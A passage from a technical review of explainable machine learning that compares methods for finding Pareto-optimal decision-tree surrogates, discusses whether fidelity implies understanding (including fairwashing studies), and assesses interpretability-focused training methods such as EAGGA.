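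The number of Pareto-optimal diagrams also fell as the samples grew, from seven to five when the aeroplane sample increased from 333 to 555, and from seven to four when the loan sample increased from 365 to 608. At least part of each front therefore reflected the particular sample rather than the model.

### Scoring a tree

Joshi and colleagues use the same measure of correctness but consider only trees. They calculate explainability as:

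explainability = (B − m) × (W + 1) + total weight of the questions used

B is the largest number of questions allowed, m is the number the tree uses, and W is the highest weight the user gives to any question. In their tests, B is 5. For the aeroplane, the weights are 4 for time of day, 3 for position and 1 for clouds, so each unused question adds 5 points. A tree that asks about position and then time leaves three questions unused and scores 3 × 5 + 3 + 4 = 22.

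The score also equals 25 minus a penalty for each question: 1 for time, 2 for position and 4 for clouds. Joshi and colleagues intend the formula to favour smaller trees first and to consider the user's preferences only among trees of the same size, but it doesn't always do so. A tree with one question about position and three about time, each on a different branch, scores 20, while a tree with only two questions, about clouds and position, scores 19. With these weights, an unused question would have to earn at least 17 points, not 5, for the smaller tree always to win.

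### Proposing trees and checking them

Their program, ALPO, spends half its time proposing trees and the other half checking them. It proposes trees with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from board-game programs. The search starts with one blank node and fills in one node at a time, with either a question or a final answer. It completes each partial tree at random, calculates both scores for the result, and uses them to decide which ones to explore further. At first it considers only a few ways to continue each partial tree, and it adds more as it returns to that tree. Throughout, it keeps only the trees that are not dominated by any other tree found so far.

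ALPO then checks each proposed tree with a SAT solver. The solver looks for another tree with at most five questions that dominates the proposed one and lies inside the slack window. If the solver finds one, ALPO replaces the proposed tree with it and checks the new tree the same way. If the solver proves that none exists, ALPO certifies the tree as locally Pareto-optimal. The loop must end because each replacement raises at least one score without lowering the other, and there are finitely many trees.

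This check is usually easier than the MaxSAT problem because the solver only has to answer a yes-or-no question within a narrow window, rather than find the best of all possible trees.

If time runs out, ALPO returns both its certified trees and those it has not finished checking. Joshi and colleagues prove that every certified tree is locally Pareto-optimal, and that every unfinished tree is at least as good on both scores as some tree from the first stage. The user therefore gets at least one tree whenever the first stage finds any. The full method also produces its results one at a time, but it must solve a complete MaxSAT problem before returning the first.

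### What ALPO found in 20 minutes

Joshi and colleagues compared ALPO with Synplicate, the program from the 2021 study, which they adapted to search for trees. Each had 20 minutes per benchmark. The four main benchmarks were the aeroplane module, which they call AutoTaxi, and small neural networks trained on the public datasets Balance Scale, Car Evaluation and Yeast.

Synplicate finished only on AutoTaxi and Balance Scale, where it found 12 Pareto-optimal points in total. ALPO's first stage found eight of them. On AutoTaxi, all but one of the proposed trees were Pareto-optimal, and the second stage replaced the remaining tree with a Pareto-optimal one. ALPO therefore found at least nine of the 12.

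On Car Evaluation and Yeast, Synplicate found nothing within the time limit, while ALPO returned at least four trees for each and certified two of them. With a five-minute limit, ALPO certified fewer trees on the four benchmarks, and Synplicate produced results only for AutoTaxi and Balance Scale, with a single tree for the latter.

ALPO is clearly more useful than Synplicate when time is short. But the evidence that its trees are close to the true front comes from the two easiest problems, which have three and four features. For Car Evaluation, with six features, and Yeast, with eight, we don't have the full front, so we can't tell how many good trees ALPO missed. The certificates don't help with this, because each one covers only a single tree.

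### How much does a certificate prove?

For AutoTaxi, the slack for correctness equals ten samples, which implies that there were about 435 samples in total. A certificate is exact, but it covers only those samples, the permitted trees and the chosen score.

The sample is the most serious limitation. Joshi and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.25 with 90% confidence, so a tree with a measured correctness of 0.918 could have a true correctness as low as 0.67. The improvement they highlight, on AutoTaxi, raised correctness from 0.916 to 0.918, a difference of about one sample in 435, and left explainability at 14.

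The tolerance of 0.25 is a worst case that covers every possible tree at once. But even for a single tree chosen in advance, the typical sampling error would be about 0.013, nearly six times the improvement. The original tree might therefore match the module more often than its replacement. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so reducing the tolerance from 0.25 to 0.002 would take about 6.8 million samples.

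A sample of that size need not make the logic problem much larger. The three AutoTaxi questions have 3, 4 and 6 possible answers, which gives 72 combinations, and the module has two possible outputs. Any number of samples therefore reduces to at most 144 distinct cases, each with a count. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) proves that merging duplicates in this way does not change which trees are optimal. In the paper's tests, merging made another exact method up to 121 times faster. MaxSAT could use the counts as the weights of its soft rules.

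Users could also test the finished trees on fresh inputs without a solver. About 15,000 new outputs from the black box would be enough to estimate the correctness of any one tree to within 0.01, with 90% confidence. Users would then know how far to trust that tree, but they would not have proof that no better tree exists. The new inputs should resemble those the model receives in use, because a tree that matches the module on randomly generated conditions may do worse on real flights.

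More samples would not remove the other limits. Joshi and colleagues divide each numerical feature into three equal ranges, so their search excludes any tree that divides a feature elsewhere. It also excludes any tree with six questions. A different set of weights could change which trees are Pareto-optimal.

### Could another method find the whole front?

SAT may not be the best way to search for trees. *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović, 2026) notes that methods based on SAT or integer programming typically handle fewer than a thousand records and trees no more than three levels deep. Specialised searches can be more than ten times faster.

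Many of these searches use dynamic programming. Once the first question has divided the data, the best subtree on one side does not depend on the subtree on the other, so the program can solve each side separately and store the results for reuse. With two objectives, it finds a Pareto front for each side and combines them, as *Optimal Decision Trees for Nonlinear Metrics* (2020) describes.

Suppose the first question divides 100 samples into two groups. In the left group, a final answer with no further questions matches the model on 40 samples, and one more question raises this to 48. In the right group, no questions, one question and two questions give 30, 33 and 39 matches. Adding up every pair gives six trees:

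| Left | Right | Total matches | Total questions, including the first | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 70 | 1 | Pareto-optimal |
| 40 | 33 | 73 | 2 | Dominated |
| 48 | 30 | 78 | 2 | Pareto-optimal |
| 40 | 39 | 79 | 3 | Dominated |
| 48 | 33 | 81 | 3 | Pareto-optimal |
| 48 | 39 | 87 | 4 | Pareto-optimal |

The program discards the two dominated trees, repeats this for every possible first question, and merges the results. It can leave dominated subtrees out when building larger trees, because replacing one with a better subtree would improve the whole tree.

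*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023) identifies which objectives allow this approach. The objectives used by Joshi and colleagues should qualify, because the number of matches and the cost of the questions add up across branches. Existing programs often require yes-or-no questions, so they would need changes to handle questions with up to six answers.

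*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) uses dynamic programming to compute complete Pareto fronts of trees for fixed classifiers. Each tree divides the people the classifier rejected into groups and recommends one change to each group, such as a higher income or a smaller loan, rather than imitating the classifier. The two objectives are the effort of making the change and the share of people for whom it fails to reverse the decision.

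With trees of up to three levels, the program finished within an hour on all four datasets. The largest, Adult, has about 50,000 records, and its front contained about 6,000 trees. It took 13 to 21 minutes on average, depending on the classifier. Chatzis and colleagues also recalculated the scores of one front on new data, and the scores changed by only 0.04 on average.

These results suggest that it may be possible to compute the complete Pareto front for problems where Synplicate found nothing. Joshi and colleagues compare ALPO only with Synplicate, so they do not show that users must accept a local guarantee to get an answer in reasonable time.

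When several trees perform almost equally well, a list of them may be more useful than the single best one. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) present a method that lists trees with similar performance and can be stopped at any time. They apply it to trees that predict outcomes directly, but the same idea could work with a black box's outputs as the targets. A user could then choose the most sensible of several trees whose performance differs by only one or two samples.

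### Proofs and joint training

Joint training has no comparable check. Gradient descent can test only for Pareto stationarity, and a solver cannot rule out a network's possible settings as it does with small trees, because there are far too many of them.

A search with a fixed model can only choose among the available explanations, whereas joint training can also change the model. If the best tree with five questions matches the model on 70% of inputs, it may still be a poor explanation, even if it is proven to be the best.

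An organisation could also use the two approaches in sequence, first training a network together with a differentiable surrogate, then freezing the network and searching for small trees that explain it. A certificate for those trees would not show whether another network could have been more accurate or easier to explain.

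## Does a closer surrogate mean a better understood model?

A small fidelity gap means that the surrogate and the network give nearly the same outputs on the inputs tested. The surrogate may still use different features to reach those outputs, and a person who reads it may still misjudge what the network will do. Papers on surrogates often fail to distinguish between matching the network's outputs, using the same features, and helping a reader predict what the network will do. Charalampakos and colleagues, for example, write that improving fidelity gives "more trustworthy explanations", but they measure only how closely the outputs agree.

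### Two features that move together

Suppose that every house the agency has sold has one room for each 25 square metres of floor area. Its network has learned to price houses by their rooms alone, at $100,000 plus $50,000 per room. Here are two possible surrogates:

- Formula A: $100,000 plus $2,000 per square metre
- Formula B: $100,000 plus $4,000 per square metre, minus $50,000 per room

| House | Floor area (m²) | Rooms | Network | Formula A | Formula B |
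|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 4 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 3 | 150 | 6 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 4 | 200 | 8 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| New: a loft | 150 | 2 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |

Both formulas have a fidelity gap of zero on the four sold houses. Yet formula A uses only floor area, which the network ignores, and formula B gives an extra room a negative effect, although the network adds $50,000 for it. An owner who read formula A would expect to gain $50,000 by making the living room 25 square metres bigger, but the network's valuation would not change. The mistake affects the gap only when the data include a house like the loft, with an unusual number of rooms for its size.

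Infinitely many formulas fit these four houses perfectly, so least squares can't distinguish between them. A penalty for extra terms would rule out formula B, but formula A would still score the same as the correct one.

This can happen even when the two features aren't perfectly correlated. If their correlation is 0.99, the best formula based on floor area alone matches a network that uses only rooms with an R² of 0.99², or about 0.98. That is higher than the best R² Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos report for the Adult data, 0.97.

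Joint training would not correct the mistake either, because a gap of zero gives neither model a reason to change.

The agency could find the problem by measuring the gap on invented houses that break the usual pattern. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that various options exist between matching a model on a finite set of points and matching it over the entire feature space. A formula that matched the network for every combination of area and rooms would have to contain the right features, because changing one feature at a time would change both models' predictions by the same amount.

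Even then, the network might calculate prices differently from the surrogate. One part could add $10,000 too much to every price and another part subtract it. This matters to an engineer who wants to edit the network, but probably not to a seller who wants to know what would raise a valuation.

Readers can learn very little from a formula with 70 terms, even if it contains all the right features. We can only find out whether they understand it by testing them.

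### Surrogates that hide unfairness

Research on manipulated explanations shows how much a close surrogate can leave out about a model. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) looked for surrogates that closely imitate an unfair model but appear fairer. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

| Data | Groups compared | Model's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Agreement |
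|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Racial groups | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

In both cases, the surrogate appeared less than half as unfair as the model. On Adult, gender was the second most important feature in the model and the least important in the surrogate.

An agreement of 90.8% is low enough to allow this. A surrogate can lower the unfairness from 0.13 to 0.058 by changing the answer from unfavourable to favourable for just 7.2% of the women. If women make up a third of the people, that is 2.4% of all the answers, so a surrogate could agree with the model on 97.6% of people and still look less than half as unfair.

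In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) computed Pareto fronts of surrogates' fidelity against their unfairness, using four datasets, several kinds of black box and four definitions of unfairness. In every combination, they found a linear surrogate that was at most half as unfair as the model. These surrogates agreed with the model on more than 96% of cases in the bank marketing data, 92% in Adult, 90% in the credit card default data and 81% in COMPAS.

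The surrogates were only slightly less faithful to the model than ordinary ones, and they matched it about as well for people outside the group used to build them as for people in it. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that changes in fidelity alone are not a viable way to detect manipulation. They suggest examining all the surrogates that match a model closely and reporting the range of unfairness among them. If the range is wide, a single surrogate is weak evidence about how fair the model is.

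Local explanations have the same weakness. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) presents a classifier that classified defendants by race alone, yet LIME ranked an irrelevant feature as the most important for every defendant in the test data. Researchers are still working on defences against such attacks, including *SHLIME* (2025).

These three studies tested models but did not test the people who read the explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, ran a user study with experts in the field where the model would be used and found that misleading explanations could persuade them to trust a problematic model. They warn that an explanation can have high fidelity without reflecting the model's biases.

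### When the gap is also the training target

The joint-training studies were not trying to deceive anyone, but the same freedom exists in them because many networks have the same prediction loss and the same gap, and the training objective does not distinguish between them. Because the gap is now a training target as well as a measurement, training may also reduce it in ways that make the network no easier to understand, such as squeezing its outputs into a narrow range.

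This worry applies less to joint training, because joint training changes the model's decisions, while manipulating a surrogate changes only how an unfair model is described. The 2025 experiments support this, since the gap between the network and its surrogate was much smaller when the network was trained to reduce that gap as well as its own error.

Closer agreement also leaves less room for hidden unfairness. Suppose that the surrogate and the network disagree about a share d of people, and that the smaller of the two groups makes up a share p. In the worst case, all the disagreements fall in the smaller group and point the same way, so:

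difference in unfairness ≤ d / p

When the smaller group is a third of the people, a disagreement of 9.2% allows the two unfairness figures to differ by up to 0.28. If joint training reduced the disagreement to 1%, they could differ by at most 0.03. An auditor could then learn roughly how unfair the network is by comparing the surrogate's answers for the two groups. But this bound applies to yes-or-no answers. Many of those could still differ when the gap between numerical outputs is small, since many outputs may lie close to the cut-off.

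The reply covers only the kind of data used to measure the gap, and it doesn't cover the choice of features. In the loft example, the network does give formula A's prices for every house the agency has sold, and it does ignore floor area.

There is some evidence that joint training makes networks simpler even on inputs outside the original data. In the tests with LIME, where added noise partly broke up the correlations between features, local formulas usually fitted the jointly trained networks better. These tests don't show whether the single global formula remained accurate on the noisy inputs. The researchers could check this by comparing the formula with the network on those inputs, which would take very little computation.

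Both papers leave wider evaluation to future work. Charalampakos and colleagues suggest judging explanations by more than fidelity. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos propose adding other measures, including faithfulness, to the training objective. An explanation is usually considered faithful if the features it ranks highly are the ones that affect the model's output most. Measuring faithfulness would reveal the problem with formula A, because changing the floor area alone has no effect on the network.

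Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos also say that users' real experience of the explanations "is not clear". They hope to collect feedback from many people, learn how measures such as fidelity relate to that experience, and then train models on the result. This would bring people into the evaluation, but the new target would have a similar problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani's study suggests that people can feel confident about a model they have misunderstood, so training for a good experience might produce explanations that are persuasive rather than accurate. Tests of what people can do with an explanation, like the house-price task that Plumb and colleagues set, are harder to pass with explanations that are only persuasive.

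### Counting features, interactions and changes of direction

Another approach is to do without a surrogate and make the model itself simpler. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, minimise the prediction error together with three measures of complexity:

- the share of the available features that the model uses
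- the share of pairs of features that interact
- the share of features with a non-monotone effect, which raises the prediction over some of the feature's range and lowers it over the rest

If area interacts with rooms and rooms interact with garden size, the second measure also counts area and garden size as an interacting pair. This penalises models in which three or more features act together.

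The three measures are counts, so they have no useful gradient. Schneider and colleagues therefore use an evolutionary algorithm, EAGGA. Each candidate consists of a learning algorithm's settings and a plan that sorts the features into groups. One group contains the features the model may not use. Features in any other group may interact only with each other, and the plan can require all of a group's effects to be monotone. The agency's plan might leave out the street number, allow area and rooms to interact, and keep garden size separate.

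EAGGA builds its first 100 candidates using quick estimates of which features and interactions matter. It creates new candidates by copying a group of features from one candidate into another and by moving features between groups at random. It then trains a model for each new candidate, measures all four objectives, and keeps a varied set of candidates close to the Pareto front.

EAGGA takes a lot of computation mainly because it trains so many models. Charalampakos and colleagues object that this gradient-free algorithm scales poorly with the number of parameters in modern neural networks, but it does not search over a model's parameters, which the learning algorithm fits in the usual way. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that using EAGGA with neural networks would also require a network design that can enforce the groups.

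They tested EAGGA with XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many decision trees, on 20 datasets with two classes. This is part of what it found for one of them, where the task is to predict days with high ozone levels from 72 measurements:

| Model | AUC | Features used | Interacting pairs (of 2,556) | Non-monotone features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, tuned for accuracy alone | 0.915 | 72 | 2,556 | Up to 72 |
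| EAGGA, most accurate | 0.906 | 31 | About 380 | Up to 31 |
| EAGGA, no interactions | 0.895 | 32 | 0 | Up to 25 |
| EAGGA, few features | 0.878 | 5 | 0 | Up to 1 |
| EAGGA, one feature | 0.802 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear model with penalties | 0.894 | 57 | 0 | 0 |

The model with five features is the most interesting. Its AUC is 0.037 lower, but a person could see the whole model in five curves. The most accurate EAGGA model is much simpler than ordinary XGBoost by these measures, but nobody could read it directly. The same is true on a dataset with 308 features, where EAGGA's best models had an average AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.864 for XGBoost. They used 11% of the possible feature pairs, which is still about 5,200 interactions.

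Schneider and colleagues compared EAGGA's models with those of four other methods: XGBoost, a random forest, a linear model with penalties, and an additive model with a few interactions. They used hypervolume, a score that measures how much of the space of possible results a set of models dominates. EAGGA scored higher on all 20 datasets. The comparison favoured EAGGA, because it contributed a whole set of models while each of the others contributed one, and none of the others tried to reduce the three complexity measures.

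They also counted how often one of EAGGA's models dominated the competitor on the four objectives:

| Competitor | Share of runs in which EAGGA dominated it |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 81% |
| Additive model with interactions | 46% |
| XGBoost | 40% |
| Linear model with penalties | 30% |

These figures probably overstate EAGGA's advantage too. In each run, it had many chances to beat a single model on the test data. Schneider and colleagues also counted every feature in the first three competitors as non-monotone because those models did not guarantee monotonicity, even though some of the effects may have been monotone.

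A fairer test compared EAGGA with XGBoost under a standard multi-objective search, which optimised the same four objectives but could not group the features. EAGGA usually did at least as well and often much better. The standard search did better only on datasets with few features, where there is less to gain from choosing groups.

The three measures describe the model itself, so they can reveal things that the fidelity gap misses. In the loft example, they would show that the network uses only one feature, and checking which one would identify the number of rooms. A linear surrogate with 72 terms can have a gap of zero without making a model any shorter. But the measures can miss complexity too, because a single curve with 20 bends counts as one feature with one non-monotone effect.

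Schneider and colleagues argue that a model with low scores is easier to interpret, but accept that it is not necessarily interpretable. They recommend that experts check whether the chosen groups make sense. They did not test whether people understood the models.

### Telling a network which features should matter

Fouladi and Rahmani also work on the model directly, but they control how much it relies on each feature. An expert lists comparisons, such as "floor area should matter more than the age of the house", and gives a permitted range for each difference in importance. Training minimises both the prediction loss and a penalty for every difference outside its range. They combine the two gradients with the rule described earlier.

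They measure importance with integrated gradients. This method starts from a reference input, such as an average house, moves step by step to the actual one, and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way. Suppose the network adds $2,000 per square metre and the average house has 125 square metres. For a house of 175 square metres, floor area contributes $100,000. If age contributes −$25,000 and nothing else matters, dividing each contribution by the sum of their absolute values, $125,000, gives floor area a score of 0.8 and age a score of −0.2.

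This could solve the problem in the loft example. The network's score for floor area would be zero, and an expert who thought area should matter more than rooms could say so. Training could then shift the network from rooms to area without changing its price for any house the agency has sold. Neither the prediction loss nor the fidelity gap could cause that change, because it leaves both the same.

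However, scores can be negative. For a house of 75 square metres, floor area contributes −$100,000, and its score could be −0.8. The penalty averages the scores over many houses, so the negative scores of small houses can cancel the positive scores of large ones, leaving the most important feature with a score near zero. Using absolute values, or a reference house with no floor area, would avoid this.

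Fouladi and Rahmani also warn that the steps between the reference and the actual input may pass through unrealistic combinations of features, where the network can be erratic. They propose training a second network to find a more realistic path, but have not yet built it.

They tested the method on artificial data with 10 features. They first trained a small neural network, the teacher, and took the list of comparisons from it instead of from an expert. They then trained two linear models, the students, one with the penalty and one without:

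| Model | Prediction error | Penalty for wrong importance |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.85 | – |
| Student without the penalty | 1,004 | 0.0004 |
| Student with the penalty | 292 | 0.0005 |

The penalty reduced the student's error by 71%, and Fouladi and Rahmani conclude that guidance about importance can improve accuracy. They also write that the ordinary student violated the ranking by more, but the table lists a slightly smaller penalty for it. Both students' penalties are close to zero, so the ordinary student already met the requirements almost perfectly. The experiment therefore could not show whether the method corrects a model that relies on the wrong features.

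Accuracy probably improved because the ordinary student's training had stopped too early. Fouladi and Rahmani suggest that it settled in a poor minimum, but a linear model with squared error has no poor minima. If the students had the same settings as the teacher, they took about 3,800 steps. Adam typically moves each coefficient by no more than about 0.001 per step, so the coefficients could hardly have got past 4. A rough calculation from the formula that generated the data puts the best slopes near 10 and the best constant near 35. Training the ordinary student for longer, or fitting it exactly by least squares, would show how much of the improvement remains.

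The experiment involved no people either. The method makes a network's priorities match a list, which is useful if the list comes from someone who knows the subject. No one has yet tested whether the method helps people predict or question the network's decisions.
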